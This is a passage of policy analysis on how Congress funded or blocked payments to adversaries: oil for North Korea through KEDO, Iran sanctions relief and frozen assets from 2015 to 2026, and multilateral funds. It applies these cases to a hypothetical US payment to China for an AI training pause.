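Critics tried to take control of the money in September 1995. Representative Doug Bereuter, a Nebraska Republican, proposed requiring the president to notify Congress and declare the aid "vital to the national interests" before moving money to KEDO from other programmes. His resolution also urged the president not to improve relations much further without progress on missiles and on the North Korean troops near the South Korean border. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat, told the House that this amounted to a "unilateral rewriting" of the deal, according to the Congressional Record (1995).

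Eleven days later Senator Frank Murkowski of Alaska introduced a stricter bill, the U.S. Senate's *Authorization for Implementation of the Agreed Framework* (1995). It would have required an authorization and an appropriation for any spending, and a certification that North Korea was in "full compliance". The president could have waived several other conditions but not the certification. North Korea had already diverted a little of its first oil shipment to industry, so Clinton might have been unable to certify compliance even in the first year.

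Neither proposal became law. US law already barred aid to communist governments and state sponsors of terrorism, but Clinton waived the ban under Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act. That waiver power was large enough for KEDO but is too small for a $10 billion payment to China.

The table shows what happened to the administration's requests, in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Niksch, and the last column is from the Congressional Research Service (2008).

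| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Main conditions | Paid to KEDO that calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 22 | 22 | Section 614 waiver | 22 |
| 1997 | 25 | 25 | Section 614 waiver | 25 |
| 1998 | 30 | 30 | Section 614 waiver; $10 million more if other donors matched it | 50 |
| 1999 | 35 | 35 | Two instalments, each needing certifications | 65 |
| 2000 | 55 | 35 | Certifications, including one on uranium enrichment | 64 |
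| 2001 | 55 | 55 | Certifications | 75 |
| 2002 | 95 | Up to 95 | Certifications | 91 |

Congress approved the full request in every year except 2000, when it cut $20 million. Clinton found $18 million of that elsewhere in the aid budget. Payments over the seven years were about $95 million higher than the appropriations in the table, at least partly because Clinton moved money from other programmes.

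KEDO still ran short of money, mainly because the administration asked for too little. It requested $30 million for 1998, when a year's oil was expected to cost $55 million to $65 million. KEDO bought oil on credit and started that year $47 million in debt. Rust Deming, a State Department official, admitted to the senators that the administration had been too optimistic about other donors. Thomas suspected that it had also delayed raising the problem because it expected a "chilly reception" in Congress. If so, Clinton's reluctance to ask Congress for money hurt KEDO more than any vote did.

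### Late oil and North Korea's response

KEDO's delivery year ended in October, and from 1996 to 1998 KEDO met that deadline only once. It finished the 1997 deliveries in January 1998 and the 1998 deliveries in February 1999. North Korea eventually received almost exactly 500,000 tons for each year.

The timing still mattered. In some months no oil arrived, but in October 1996 KEDO delivered 103,500 tons, more than a fifth of the yearly total. North Korea's ports could not unload that much quickly, so tankers waited and KEDO paid about $3 million in delay charges. North Korean officials asked for firm delivery dates. When KEDO finally gave them a provisional schedule in February 1999, it warned that the donors' legislatures had to approve the funding.

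North Korea protested without ending the freeze. In April 1998 it halted work on sealing the fuel rods, began permitted maintenance at the plutonium plant, and threatened to withdraw from the deal. It let the sealing resume that autumn, after talks in which it seemed to accept oil deliveries up to the end of December. In September 1999 GAO reported that larger contributions and lower prices had made shipments more regular, but it was unsure whether KEDO could pay for the rest of that year's oil.

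American critics could also complain every year that North Korea was diverting some of the oil. KEDO had meters at the seven plants that burned it, but the meters failed during power cuts and did not cover oil in storage or in transit. State Department officials thought that North Korea had used a small share, perhaps 5%, for other purposes.

### The missile test and the underground site

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that North Korea was digging a huge underground complex at Kumchangri, which US intelligence suspected was for nuclear weapons. On 31 August North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. Two days later congressional appropriators adopted changes to the foreign aid bill that put the deal at risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *Framework Funds Endangered by North Korean Missile Test, Digging*.

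The House bill included no money for KEDO. The Senate bill provided the $35 million, but only if the president certified that North Korea had no nuclear activity outside the deal and was not selling ballistic missiles to sponsors of terrorism. Madeleine Albright, by then secretary of state, said she would recommend a veto unless the bill changed.

The 1994 deal did not cover missiles. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (1998), in *Breach of Contract in Korea*, argued that the deal became a target in every dispute with North Korea, and that Clinton might find the missile certification impossible. They quoted Defense Secretary William Cohen, who said that North Korea could be producing plutonium again within weeks if it treated missing money as a breach. The critics' position was also understandable, because voters would not easily accept free oil for a country that had just tested a long-range missile.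 One grudging supporter of the talks told a U.S. Senate hearing that the launch had weakened "already reticent support" for them.

The final law, signed on 21 October, provided the full $35 million but withheld all of it until March 1999 (Northeast Asia Peace and Security Network, 1998). To release the first $15 million, the president had to certify that North Korea was complying with the deal, was helping to store the fuel rods and had not significantly diverted American aid, and that talks between the two Koreas were progressing. The remaining $20 million was available from June, once the United States and North Korea had agreed how to resolve the concerns about underground construction and had made "significant progress" on missiles.

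Clinton could waive these conditions by declaring the money vital to national security. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block* (1998) calls the waiver the key to the compromise, because it let critics record their anger without stopping the oil shipments. Clinton made both certifications in 1999.

Congress also required President Clinton to appoint a senior coordinator to review the whole policy on North Korea. He chose William Perry, the former defence secretary, who recommended keeping the Agreed Framework and negotiating separately on missiles. American inspectors visited Kumchangri in May 1999 and again a year later. They reported no evidence of nuclear activity, although North Korea may have removed equipment beforehand.

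North Korea had agreed to the inspections in March 1999 in return for at least 500,000 tons of food, though officially American food aid had nothing to do with security. The United States shipped food worth $222 million that year, more than three times its payment to KEDO. Most of it came from surplus crops that the Agriculture Department could give away without a specific vote in Congress, so Clinton had less trouble providing $222 million in food than finding $35 million for oil.

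### The uranium certification

Congress added a harder condition for fiscal 2000, requiring Clinton to certify that North Korea was not trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. In February 2000 he certified that North Korea was complying with the deal but waived the uranium condition, saying the evidence was "inconclusive". *Implementing the DPRK Nuclear Deal* (Sokolski 2000) reports that Benjamin Gilman, a New York Republican, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how both statements could be true.

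The waiver released the money but lost Clinton support in the House. In July 1999 the House had voted 305 to 120 to require approval from both chambers before any American nuclear technology went to North Korea. The Senate removed that requirement, and after the waiver the House passed it again by 374 to 6. Two days later the House voted 334 to 85 against making taxpayers liable for an accident at the new reactors. General Electric would not supply turbines without protection from that liability.

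These votes were about the reactors and did not affect the oil shipments. Sokolski notes that even critics in Congress supported the shipments because they feared that ending them would cause a crisis.

### Why the deal collapsed

In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. In November, at the Bush administration's urging, KEDO's board suspended oil shipments from December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted Yongbyon, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By April it claimed to have nuclear weapons and to have almost finished extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

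One explanation is that the United States paid late and gave North Korea a reason to cheat, and some evidence supports this. North Korean officials told KEDO's director in November 1997 that some people in Pyongyang wanted to resume the nuclear programme because progress was too slow. The pause in sealing the fuel rods followed months of late oil deliveries. North Korea later cited the loss of the oil to justify restarting Yongbyon.

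But North Korea also wanted the United States to lift sanctions faster and KEDO to build the reactors sooner. By 2002, outside observers estimated that the reactors would be finished well after 2010, a far more serious delay than oil arriving in January instead of October. The cutoff that North Korea complained about in 2002 was KEDO's decision, and Congress had allowed up to the full $95 million for that year.

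The other explanation is that North Korea was always going to cheat. Niksch's 2003 update of *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* dates the enrichment programme to about 1995, when North Korea reportedly agreed to trade missile technology for Pakistani enrichment technology. If that is right, the cheating began before the oil was seriously late. According to a CIA report, North Korea tried to buy large quantities of centrifuge equipment in late 2001, though Congress had approved the full request that year.

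The evidence on enrichment was uncertain at the time. In 2007 American intelligence officials expressed less confidence that the programme had continued, but in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The plant makes the claim that the Americans invented the programme hard to believe, though it does not prove how far the programme had got by 2002.

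Late funding therefore looks like a minor cause. North Korea's uranium enrichment better explains why trust broke down, but it did not automatically end the deal. The Clinton administration reportedly learned of the enrichment programme in 1998 or 1999 and kept paying for the oil. In 2002 South Korea reportedly argued against suspending shipments. The CIA thought that enriched uranium might give North Korea a bomb in 2004, while plutonium from the stored fuel rods could supply four to six bombs in about six months. When the Bush administration stopped the oil to punish the enrichment, it lost the freeze on plutonium, the faster route to a bomb. KEDO abandoned the reactors in spring 2006, after South Korea and Japan had spent about $1.5 billion on them, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

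The same choice could arise in an AI pause. Inspectors might confirm that every declared Chinese data centre had stopped large training runs, and American intelligence might then find evidence of a small secret data centre. If the United States ended the payments, China might resume large runs at all the declared ones. Continuing to pay would mean asking Congress to fund a government that was cheating, and a law that required certification of full compliance would block the payments unless it included a waiver.

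### How a yearly vote reopens the bargain

Under the 1994 terms, North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for oil and reactors. By fiscal 1999, the year's oil money also depended on talks with South Korea, an underground site and progress on missiles, and the next year Congress added a condition on uranium enrichment. Some of these demands were sensible, and enrichment did breach North Korea's promises. But the spending law gave North Korea nothing extra for meeting them, and Congress could add more with each new appropriation.

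The risk to the recipient can be estimated from two numbers. Let d be the chance that a serious dispute breaks out in a given year, and s the chance that such a dispute stops the payment. The chance that payments continue for n years is then:

(1 − d × s)ⁿ

If d is one half and s is one fifth, a ten-year promise has about a 35% chance of surviving. A waiver that halves s raises the chance to about 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, and KEDO did better than these odds, since its funding survived seven yearly appropriations.

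China would probably be more exposed. A serious dispute with the United States over Taiwan, spying, trade or hacking is close to certain in any year, so d would be about 1. With s still at one fifth, each payment would have an 80% chance of being made, as in the earlier example of five instalments, and only about one in nine ten-year promises would survive. Leaving Taiwan out of the agreement would not prevent this, because the Agreed Framework did not cover missiles either.

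KEDO also survived because the sums were small. Clinton could cover a shortfall of $15 million or $20 million from other aid accounts, and KEDO could borrow until the money arrived. Neither would work if Congress cut a $10 billion payment to China to $5 billion. The president would have to admit that the United States had not paid in full, and Beijing might copy North Korea's tactic of suspending something small, for example by keeping inspectors out of one data centre until the spending bill passed.

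## Sanctions relief and frozen money for Iran, 2015 to 2026

Congress had to approve the money for North Korea's oil each year, but a president can usually grant sanctions relief without asking Congress. He can let a rival withdraw its own frozen money or sell its own oil, and to stop him Congress has to pass a bill, which he can veto. Presidents Obama, Biden and Trump all offered Iran money this way between 2015 and 2026. Congress blocked none of the offers, although the House voted heavily against Obama's and Biden's.

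### How a president releases a rival's money

Much of Iran's frozen money is payment for oil it has already sold. In 2011 Congress threatened sanctions against foreign banks that did business with certain Iranian banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), countries that were significantly reducing their purchases of Iranian oil could keep buying some if they held the payments in their own domestic banks. Iran owned this money but could not move it home. The president can waive these sanctions for 120 days at a time by sending Congress a report and a certification.

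The president has more freedom with sanctions that he or an earlier president imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can suspend those by publishing a "general licence", which permits business that would otherwise be illegal. Companies that meet its terms can use it without applying.

This kind of relief is easy to take back. OFAC can revoke a general licence at any time without notice, as Just Security's *Expert Q&A* explains, and a waiver lapses unless the president renews it. Only Congress can permanently end the sanctions it wrote into law.

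Obama used these powers before the main nuclear deal with Iran. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran froze parts of its nuclear programme, and by 2015 the United States was letting it withdraw about $700 million of its own money each month. Congress never voted on these instalments, and Obama could have stopped them if Iran had cheated. If the rival had enough frozen money, a similar schedule would suit an AI pause, with money released each month after the inspectors reported.

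### The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act

By early 2015 many members of Congress feared that Obama would sign a lasting deal with Iran and lift sanctions before they could object. That May, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The only senator to vote no, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, wanted any deal submitted as a treaty.

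INARA requires the president to send Congress the text of any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, with all related documents, within five days of reaching it. He must also certify that the agreement meets American non-proliferation goals and does not endanger national security. The secretary of state must report on whether the United States could detect cheating. Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, during which the president may not relax statutory sanctions.

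Congress can approve the agreement, disapprove it or do nothing. If it does nothing, the president can grant the relief after the 30 days. To disapprove, Congress must pass a resolution in the same way as a bill, so the president can veto it. Even if the resolution became law, the Congressional Research Service notes, it would stop only the sanctions relief and leave the agreement in place.

Congress could have written a law that allowed sanctions relief only after Congress voted to approve the deal, but Obama would almost certainly have vetoed it. He accepted the weaker version, which let members vote on the deal but gave them little chance of stopping it.

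### How the 2015 deal survived

Iran, the United States and five other powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July 2015. Iran later shipped out 98% of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, according to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*. In return, the United States and Europe suspended their nuclear-related sanctions. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew estimated that Iran had more than $100 billion frozen abroad but could freely use only about half, because it had already committed the rest.

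Most members of Congress opposed the deal. On 10 September the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two votes short of the 60 needed. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to end debate. Two later attempts also failed. On 11 September the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal. The table compares the deal's support with what it would have needed under other rules.

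| Rule | Support needed | Support in September 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 42 | Fails |
| Ordinary law approving the deal | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 162 and 42 | Fails |
| INARA, keeping disapproval from a final Senate vote | 41 senators | 42 | Survives |
| INARA, sustaining a veto | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 42 and 162 | Survives |

Obama did not need to use his veto. The 58 votes may also overstate how many senators wanted to block the deal. By then, enough Democrats had promised to support it that a senator could vote against it without being responsible for the consequences of blocking it.

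INARA gave opponents a second opportunity by requiring the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. If he did not, Congress had 60 days to use a faster procedure to restore the sanctions. President Trump refused to certify in October 2017, when Republicans controlled both chambers, but Congress did not restore any sanctions in that time.

Trump then withdrew from the deal in May 2018 on his own authority, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Cotton and 46 other Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in March 2015 that a future president could revoke an agreement made without Congress "with the stroke of a pen". Beijing would have to consider that a new president ended a deal that majorities in both chambers had opposed but failed to stop.

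### The $1.7 billion settlement

The next dispute involved American public money as well as Iranian money. Before the 1979 revolution, the Shah's government paid $400 million into an account for American weapons that the United States never delivered. Iran sought to recover the money at a tribunal in The Hague. In January 2016 the Obama administration settled the claim for $1.7 billion, the original $400 million plus about $1.3 billion in interest.

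The interest came from the Judgment Fund, which Congress created in 1956 to pay court judgments and legal settlements against the government. It is a permanent appropriation with no overall limit. When the Justice Department settles a pending or imminent case, the Treasury can pay without a new vote in Congress. The administration argued the settlement was a good bargain, because the tribunal might have awarded Iran much more.

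The way the money was delivered did far more political damage than the legal basis for paying it. A plane carrying the first $400 million in euros, Swiss francs and other foreign banknotes reached Tehran on 17 January, the day Iran let four American prisoners leave. The administration had announced the settlement but not the cash, which the *Wall Street Journal* revealed in August. Officials said they used cash because sanctions had cut Iran off from normal banking, and denied paying a ransom. The State Department then admitted it had held back the cash until the prisoners were on their way.

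In September 2016, after the money had been sent, the House voted 254 to 163 for a bill to prohibit further such payments to Iran. The Senate never took up the bill.

The Judgment Fund would be little help in paying China to join an AI pause, because a promise to stop training AI models does not give China a legal claim against the United States. China has no known claim close to $10 billion. If the two governments invented one, Congress would probably, and reasonably, see the settlement as a way around its control over public money.

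### The $6 billion in Qatar

In September 2023 the Biden administration waived the sanctions that had kept about $6 billion of Iran's oil earnings in South Korean banks. The banks could then send the money to restricted accounts in Qatar, and the United States and Iran each released five prisoners. The administration avoided using cash or American public money. Iran could use the funds only for humanitarian purchases such as food and medicine, and the payments would go to approved suppliers rather than to Tehran.

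Opponents still called it a ransom, and Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi, made the restrictions harder to defend by telling NBC that his government would decide how to spend the money. On 7 October, Hamas, which Iran had armed and funded for years, attacked Israel. Iran had not yet spent any of the $6 billion, and American officials did not show that any of it had paid for the attack. Within a week, the United States and Qatar quietly agreed to keep Iran from using the accounts.

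On 30 November the House voted 307 to 119 for a bill to block the money permanently, with 90 Democrats in favor. The majority was large enough to override a veto in the House, but the Senate's Democratic leaders did not bring the bill to a vote, so it never reached Biden.

Iran released the prisoners, then lost access to the money a few weeks later because of a war that the bargain did not cover. North Korea had the same trouble with its oil, but in Iran's case the president withdrew the benefit before Congress could act. China might also make a concession it could not reverse, such as disclosing information about its secret data centres, before the United States paid.

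### Why "it is their own money" persuaded few opponents

Supporters of all these deals could say that at least some of the money already belonged to Iran. That is a good answer to taxpayers who object to the cost, but most opponents objected to what Iran would do with the money, which it could not spend while the accounts were frozen. The restrictions on the $6 billion did not resolve that objection either, because using the money for aid could free Iran's other funds for other purposes.

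When senators talk about Iran, they nearly always focus on what Iran gains rather than what the United States spends. The United States also gives up a bargaining advantage when it releases frozen money, a loss that doesn't appear in any budget.

Ownership of the money was also disputed. American victims of attacks sponsored by Iran had won large judgments against it in US courts. In 2000 Congress paid some of them from public money, up to the amount in the old weapons account, and barred the government from returning that account to Iran until it had dealt with the victims' claims. The Obama administration said the 2016 settlement met this condition, but critics thought the government had paid out the same $400 million twice. The $1.3 billion in interest was a debt the government had agreed to pay, but it came from the US Treasury, so it was hard to call it Iran's money.

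Congress can give a country's frozen money to someone else. In April 2016 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let victims' families collect about $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. A rival could therefore lose its frozen assets before it finished negotiating a deal with the United States to release them.

### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump had attacked the 2015 deal for years. In February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. During a ceasefire in April, negotiators discussed releasing $20 billion of frozen funds in return for Iran's enriched uranium. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump repeatedly said "no" when an interviewer asked whether he would make that trade.

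Two months later, on 17 June, he accepted a larger deal, signing a 14-point memorandum of understanding with President Masoud Pezeshkian that gave negotiators 60 days to reach a final agreement. Iran repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons and agreed not to change its nuclear programme during the talks. It also accepted that it would have to dilute its enriched uranium, by a method the two governments had yet to agree on. The United States promised to begin lifting its naval blockade and, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), to let Iran sell its oil freely at once.

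ABC News' *Several notable Republican senators break with Trump over Iran agreement* (2026) reports that the United States would work to unfreeze $24 billion in Iranian assets, four times the amount moved to Qatar in 2023. It would also help create a $300 billion fund for reconstruction and development, a sum comparable to Iran's annual economic output.

The United States did not promise to pay into that fund. According to the text quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Congress Receives Iran Deal and Some Senate Republicans Immediately Criticize It*, it agreed to develop a plan "with regional partners" worth at least $300 billion and to grant the licences the money would need. The two governments left the details for the final agreement. Drafts had suggested that the United States would help with the cost, but Trump said, "We're not putting up 10 cents." Officials said the money would come from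 other countries in the region, but none of those countries had signed the memorandum, so it did not bind them to pay.

Trump's assurance did not satisfy several senior Republicans. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, acknowledged that taxpayers would not pay for the fund, but said it would make Iran's gains from Obama's deal "look like a pittance". He also opposed unfreezing any money in return for another 60 days of talks. Ted Cruz of Texas called giving Iran billions "an exceptionally bad idea". Cotton, by then chairman of the Intelligence Committee, worried about wasting American leverage.

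Other objections had little to do with the fund. John Cornyn of Texas feared that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz again whenever it liked. Mike Rounds of South Dakota worried more about the frozen assets and asked what would stop Iran from giving them to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it supports. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana called the memorandum "the worst foreign policy blunder in decades".

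A president who persuaded Japan or the Gulf states to pay China for an AI pause should expect much the same complaints, because China would still receive the money even though it wasn't American.

### What Congress received

Trump at first seemed happy to involve Congress. "Send it to Congress, please," he said, according to JINSA's *Congress Must Review Iran MOU* (2026). Senators of both parties were demanding a review. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, expected Congress to review and vote on any nuclear deal, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Senators demand congressional review in Iran nuclear negotiations* (2026).

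The White House sent Congress the text on 18 June, one day after the signing, but left out most of what INARA requires. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, lists the omissions in FDD's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). Trump had not certified that the deal met American goals, and the secretary of state had not reported on whether the United States could verify it. The White House had evidently also not sent the "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them in writing, that Vice President JD Vance had mentioned.

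The administration did not observe the 30-day wait. OFAC issued a general licence for Iranian oil dated 21 June, almost four weeks before the ban on relief was due to end. The administration apparently relied on a Justice Department opinion that some or all of INARA did not apply, but it had not published the opinion or explained the argument.

Its lawyers may have argued that the memorandum only set up later talks about the nuclear programme. The Congressional Research Service, writing before the text was public, thought an "agreement to agree" might fall outside the law. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, rejects that argument in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*. Iran had promised to keep its programme unchanged during the talks, which is a present commitment, and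 INARA also covers political commitments that are not legally binding, so Goldsmith's reading fits the text better.

Kittrie and Duncan Hollis, both former State Department lawyers, disagree about how to handle Iran's nuclear programme. But they agree in *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the administration should either obey INARA or explain why it does not apply.

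Goldsmith doubted that anyone would enforce the law. A lawsuit would need a plaintiff with the right to sue, and neither members of Congress nor competing oil companies clearly qualified. Congress could vote to disapprove the memorandum, but it would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. It does not appear to have held such a vote before the deal collapsed.

Some supporters of the memorandum thought INARA was the problem. Just Security's repeal article argued that Trump could not both obey the law and keep his promise of immediate relief, and that delay might restart the war. That is a serious objection to a 30-day wait during a ceasefire. An AI pause would be easier to fit around a review, since the two governments could agree in advance that the first payment would come after the review.

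### What Iran received

The oil licence lasted 16 days, all within the period when INARA forbade sanctions relief. Iranian attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz led to American air strikes, and on 7 July OFAC announced that it was revoking the licence (*Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License*, 2026). Companies had ten days to finish their business and had to put any payments they still owed to sanctioned Iranians into blocked accounts in the United States.

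It is unclear how much Iran earned. Kittrie and Hollis mention reports that the relief was worth billions of dollars, but Just Security's sanctions experts explain that the licence was hard to use. It did not permit business with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces that plays a large part in the oil trade and is listed by the United States as a terrorist organisation. The State Department also gave no sign of waiving the sanctions that Congress had written into law, so foreign buyers still risked punishment. Given these limits and the short time available, Iran probably earned much less than the promise to let it sell oil freely would suggest.

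The frozen money is even harder to trace because the two governments described different deals. Before the signing, a senior US official told Reuters that Iran would get none of the money until it had carried out its side of the agreement, according to Iran International's *Iran gets no frozen assets until deal commitments met, US says* (2026). On 23 June, The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026) reported that Washington had not confirmed Iran's $12 billion figure, though American officials suggested that Iran would spend unfrozen money on American goods.

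Two days later another official promised that the funds would never "touch Iran", in the words of the New York Post's *Frozen funds will never 'touch Iran' under Trump-backed MOU* (2026). But Pezeshkian told Iranians that $6 billion of the $12 billion held in Qatar would return to the country, and he called the deal "a great victory", according to JNS's *Iran says Doha to unfreeze $6 billion of its assets*.

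Both governments had domestic reasons for their versions. Trump needed voters to believe that Iran would get American goods and no cash, while Pezeshkian needed to show that Iran had won its money back. They left the spending terms vague, which postponed the conflict between Putnam's two tables, international negotiation and domestic politics. Within a week of signing, they contradicted each other in public.

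Iran probably did not receive any of the $24 billion. The memorandum expired on 17 August without a final agreement, according to Arab News' *Can the US force Iran into a deal through economic pressure alone?* (2026). That week Trump announced what he called an "economic D-Day", and the Treasury threatened countries and companies that still traded with Iran (Amiri, *Trump warns of 'economic D-Day' against Iran*, 2026). Iran was still demanding the frozen assets and the $300 billion when the White House said there were no active talks, according to Gulf News' *US leader rejects return to Iran Strait deal, eyes economic pressure*.

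By 12 November Trump was saying that he no longer needed a deal and that Washington had secured Iran's money (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump says US no longer needs Iran deal*). On 4 December he gave up pursuing one and kept the blockade (Charles, 2026, *Trump Declares He's Done Chasing a Deal With Iran*). The fighting in the Gulf, not Congress, had stopped the deal within three weeks of the signing.

Amiri quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group as saying that Iranian officials believed Trump would respond to any concession by asking for more. Chinese officials have watched the same events and might ask to be paid before they stop anything, the order Congress would be least likely to accept.

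### Whether a Republican president has more freedom

People often say that only Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could have opened relations with China in 1972. The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi formalized this idea in 1998. In their model, voters cannot fully judge a deal with a rival, so they consider who is proposing it. They have more reason to trust a deal proposed by a hawk, because a hawk would presumably sign only a good deal, while a dove might sign almost any.

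Suppose 100 good deals and 100 bad ones are on offer. A dovish president signs all the good ones and 80 of the bad ones, so a voter who sees a signature can be about 56% confident the deal is good (100 out of 180). A hawkish president signs 60 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, which raises the voter's confidence to about 86% (60 out of 70). The Arctic experiment by Mattes and Weeks supports this reasoning.

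The 2026 memorandum was an unusually good test of whether a president's past opposition to concessions persuades legislators that his own deal is sound. Trump, Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spent years warning that financial concessions to Iran would fuel terrorism (Kaczynski and Hansler, 2026, *Trump's Iran agreement embraces sanctions relief*). If Trump's record persuaded anyone that his deal must be sound, it should have persuaded Republicans in Congress.

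It did not persuade the most hawkish of them. Cotton, Cruz, Wicker, Cornyn, Rounds and Cassidy had voted against Obama's deal in 2015, and they disliked Trump's too. Cruz said Trump was getting "really bad advice", and Wicker hoped the intermediaries were not undermining the president's aims. By blaming his advisers, they could keep trusting Trump without taking his signature as evidence that the deal was good. Trump also had other reasons to sign. He was five months from midterm elections and fighting an unpopular war, so even a hawk in his position might have accepted a bad deal to end it.

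The comparison with 2015 still suggests that Trump had more room than Obama. All 54 Republican senators voted against Obama's deal, while the prominent Republican critics of Trump's deal were a small minority of the party's 53 senators. Many others may have disliked it, but their silence would have helped him. In 2015 the House also voted 245 to 186 that Obama had broken INARA by not submitting side agreements between Iran and the international inspectors. In 2026 the House, still under Republican control, does not appear to have held a similar vote on Trump's missing documents, although his vice president had said publicly that some of the agreements existed.

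The memorandum's critics also needed Democratic votes. Even with all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, they would have needed 13 Republicans to end debate on a resolution of disapproval and 20 to override a veto. Many Democrats were unlikely to join them because they wanted the war to end. On 24 June, The Irish Times' *Trump defends unfreezing Iran funds as US Senate rebukes him on war* (2026) reported that the Senate had rebuked Trump over the war and that he was defending the release of Iran's money. A Republican president who makes peace can keep most of his own party and win over opponents who already prefer peace, while a Democratic president who does so usually loses nearly every Republican.

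One deal that lasted three weeks cannot settle the question. Congress hardly had time to organise against it, and Trump's hold on his party is stronger than most presidents'. Goldsmith observes that nobody in 2015 imagined using INARA against a Republican president. Republicans might also have been less patient once transfers of the $24 billion had begun.

For an AI pause, a president would have the greatest advantage where Congress needs a two-thirds vote to stop him. Trump could probably keep Congress from blocking sanctions relief for China if he wanted to, especially a Democratic Congress in which many members favour slowing AI. An appropriation would still need the votes of 60 senators, and the hawks who would not trust him on Iran would be just as hard to win over on China.

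### Why China has little money to unfreeze

The Iranian example is of little help with a rival whose money is not frozen. Iran has tens of billions of dollars that it cannot use because the United States has spent decades cutting it off from banks. China has no comparable frozen funds. Its central bank holds several hundred billion dollars of US government debt, but it already collects the interest and can sell the bonds whenever it likes.

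Washington has sanctioned many Chinese companies and officials individually, for reasons such as buying Iranian oil, supplying Russia or abusing human rights in Xinjiang. Lifting those sanctions might be worth something to the companies, but their frozen assets in the United States are probably small, so a president could not free up $10 billion by releasing them.

The United States once had a large share of China's American assets under its control, having frozen them in December 1950 after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. In 1979 President Carter agreed to release them as part of a settlement in which China paid $80.5 million towards American claims for property it had seized. The frozen assets were worth roughly the same amount, which is less than 1% of the $10 billion in the example. Carter made the agreement without a vote in Congress.

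A president could in theory freeze China's bonds first and offer to return them in exchange for a pause. That would be a threat, and China would probably retaliate against American companies and investors long before it agreed to inspections. The freeze would also give other governments a reason to keep less of their money in dollars.

Sanctions relief for China would therefore mostly mean easing restrictions on trade and technology. The Iran cases still show how Congress might respond, because although INARA applies only to Iran, Congress could pass a similar law for China. It did so for Russia in 2017, creating a 30-day review of any major sanctions relief. The law passed 98 to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House, and Trump reluctantly signed it.

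A review law for a Chinese AI deal would probably be as popular as INARA, since it would let members demand a say without first deciding whether they wanted a pause. Supporters of a pause might be wise to accept one, because if Congress copied INARA exactly, a president could go ahead with the backing of only 34 senators, about half as many as a treaty would need. But opponents of a payment know how the 2015 votes turned out, and they would push for a law that blocked any relief until both chambers approved it.

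## Routing payments through multilateral funds

A president with no frozen Chinese money to release could ask Congress to pay into an international fund, which would then pay China. The United States has done this since the early 1990s through the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The fund has paid China well over $1 billion to stop making and using harmful chemicals, and Congress has kept contributing. But paying through an international body does not always prevent a cutoff. American governments have also stopped funding a UN agency because it spent a few million dollars a year in China.

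### What changes when the money goes through a fund

Suppose again that China wants $10 billion to join an AI pause. If the United States paid directly, Congress would have to vote on a budget line naming China. With a fund, the pause agreement would first set rules on who could receive money and how much each donor should give. Congress would then vote on the American contribution, which would appear in the budget under the fund's name. The fund would pool that money with other countries' contributions, and a board with one American seat would approve the grant to China.

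Pooling also lowers the American bill. If s is the American share of a payment P, and C is the most that Congress will tolerate, Congress needs only:

s × P ≤ C

In the earlier example, China needed at least 30 and Congress would pay no more than 10. If other countries paid 20 of the 30, the American share would be 10 and the deal could pass.

Routing payments through a multilateral fund works only if Congress objects to what the United States spends rather than to what the rival receives. Most critics of the Iran deals objected to what Iran received. Other countries also have to contribute. The American share of the oil money for North Korea reached 98%, and no country had agreed to pay into the $300 billion fund that Trump's memorandum promised Iran.

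### Why governments give aid through international bodies

A government that pays through a multilateral fund gives up some control over its own money. In *Why multilateralism?*, the political scientist Helen Milner (2006) argues that governments do this because voters distrust them. Voters mostly want aid to help people in need, but they suspect their own government of using it to reward allies and exporters, and they can't easily check because the people who benefit live abroad. Bodies such as the World Bank have a better reputation for giving to the poorest. A government can therefore reassure voters by giving the money to a body it does not control, and voters may then accept a larger aid budget.

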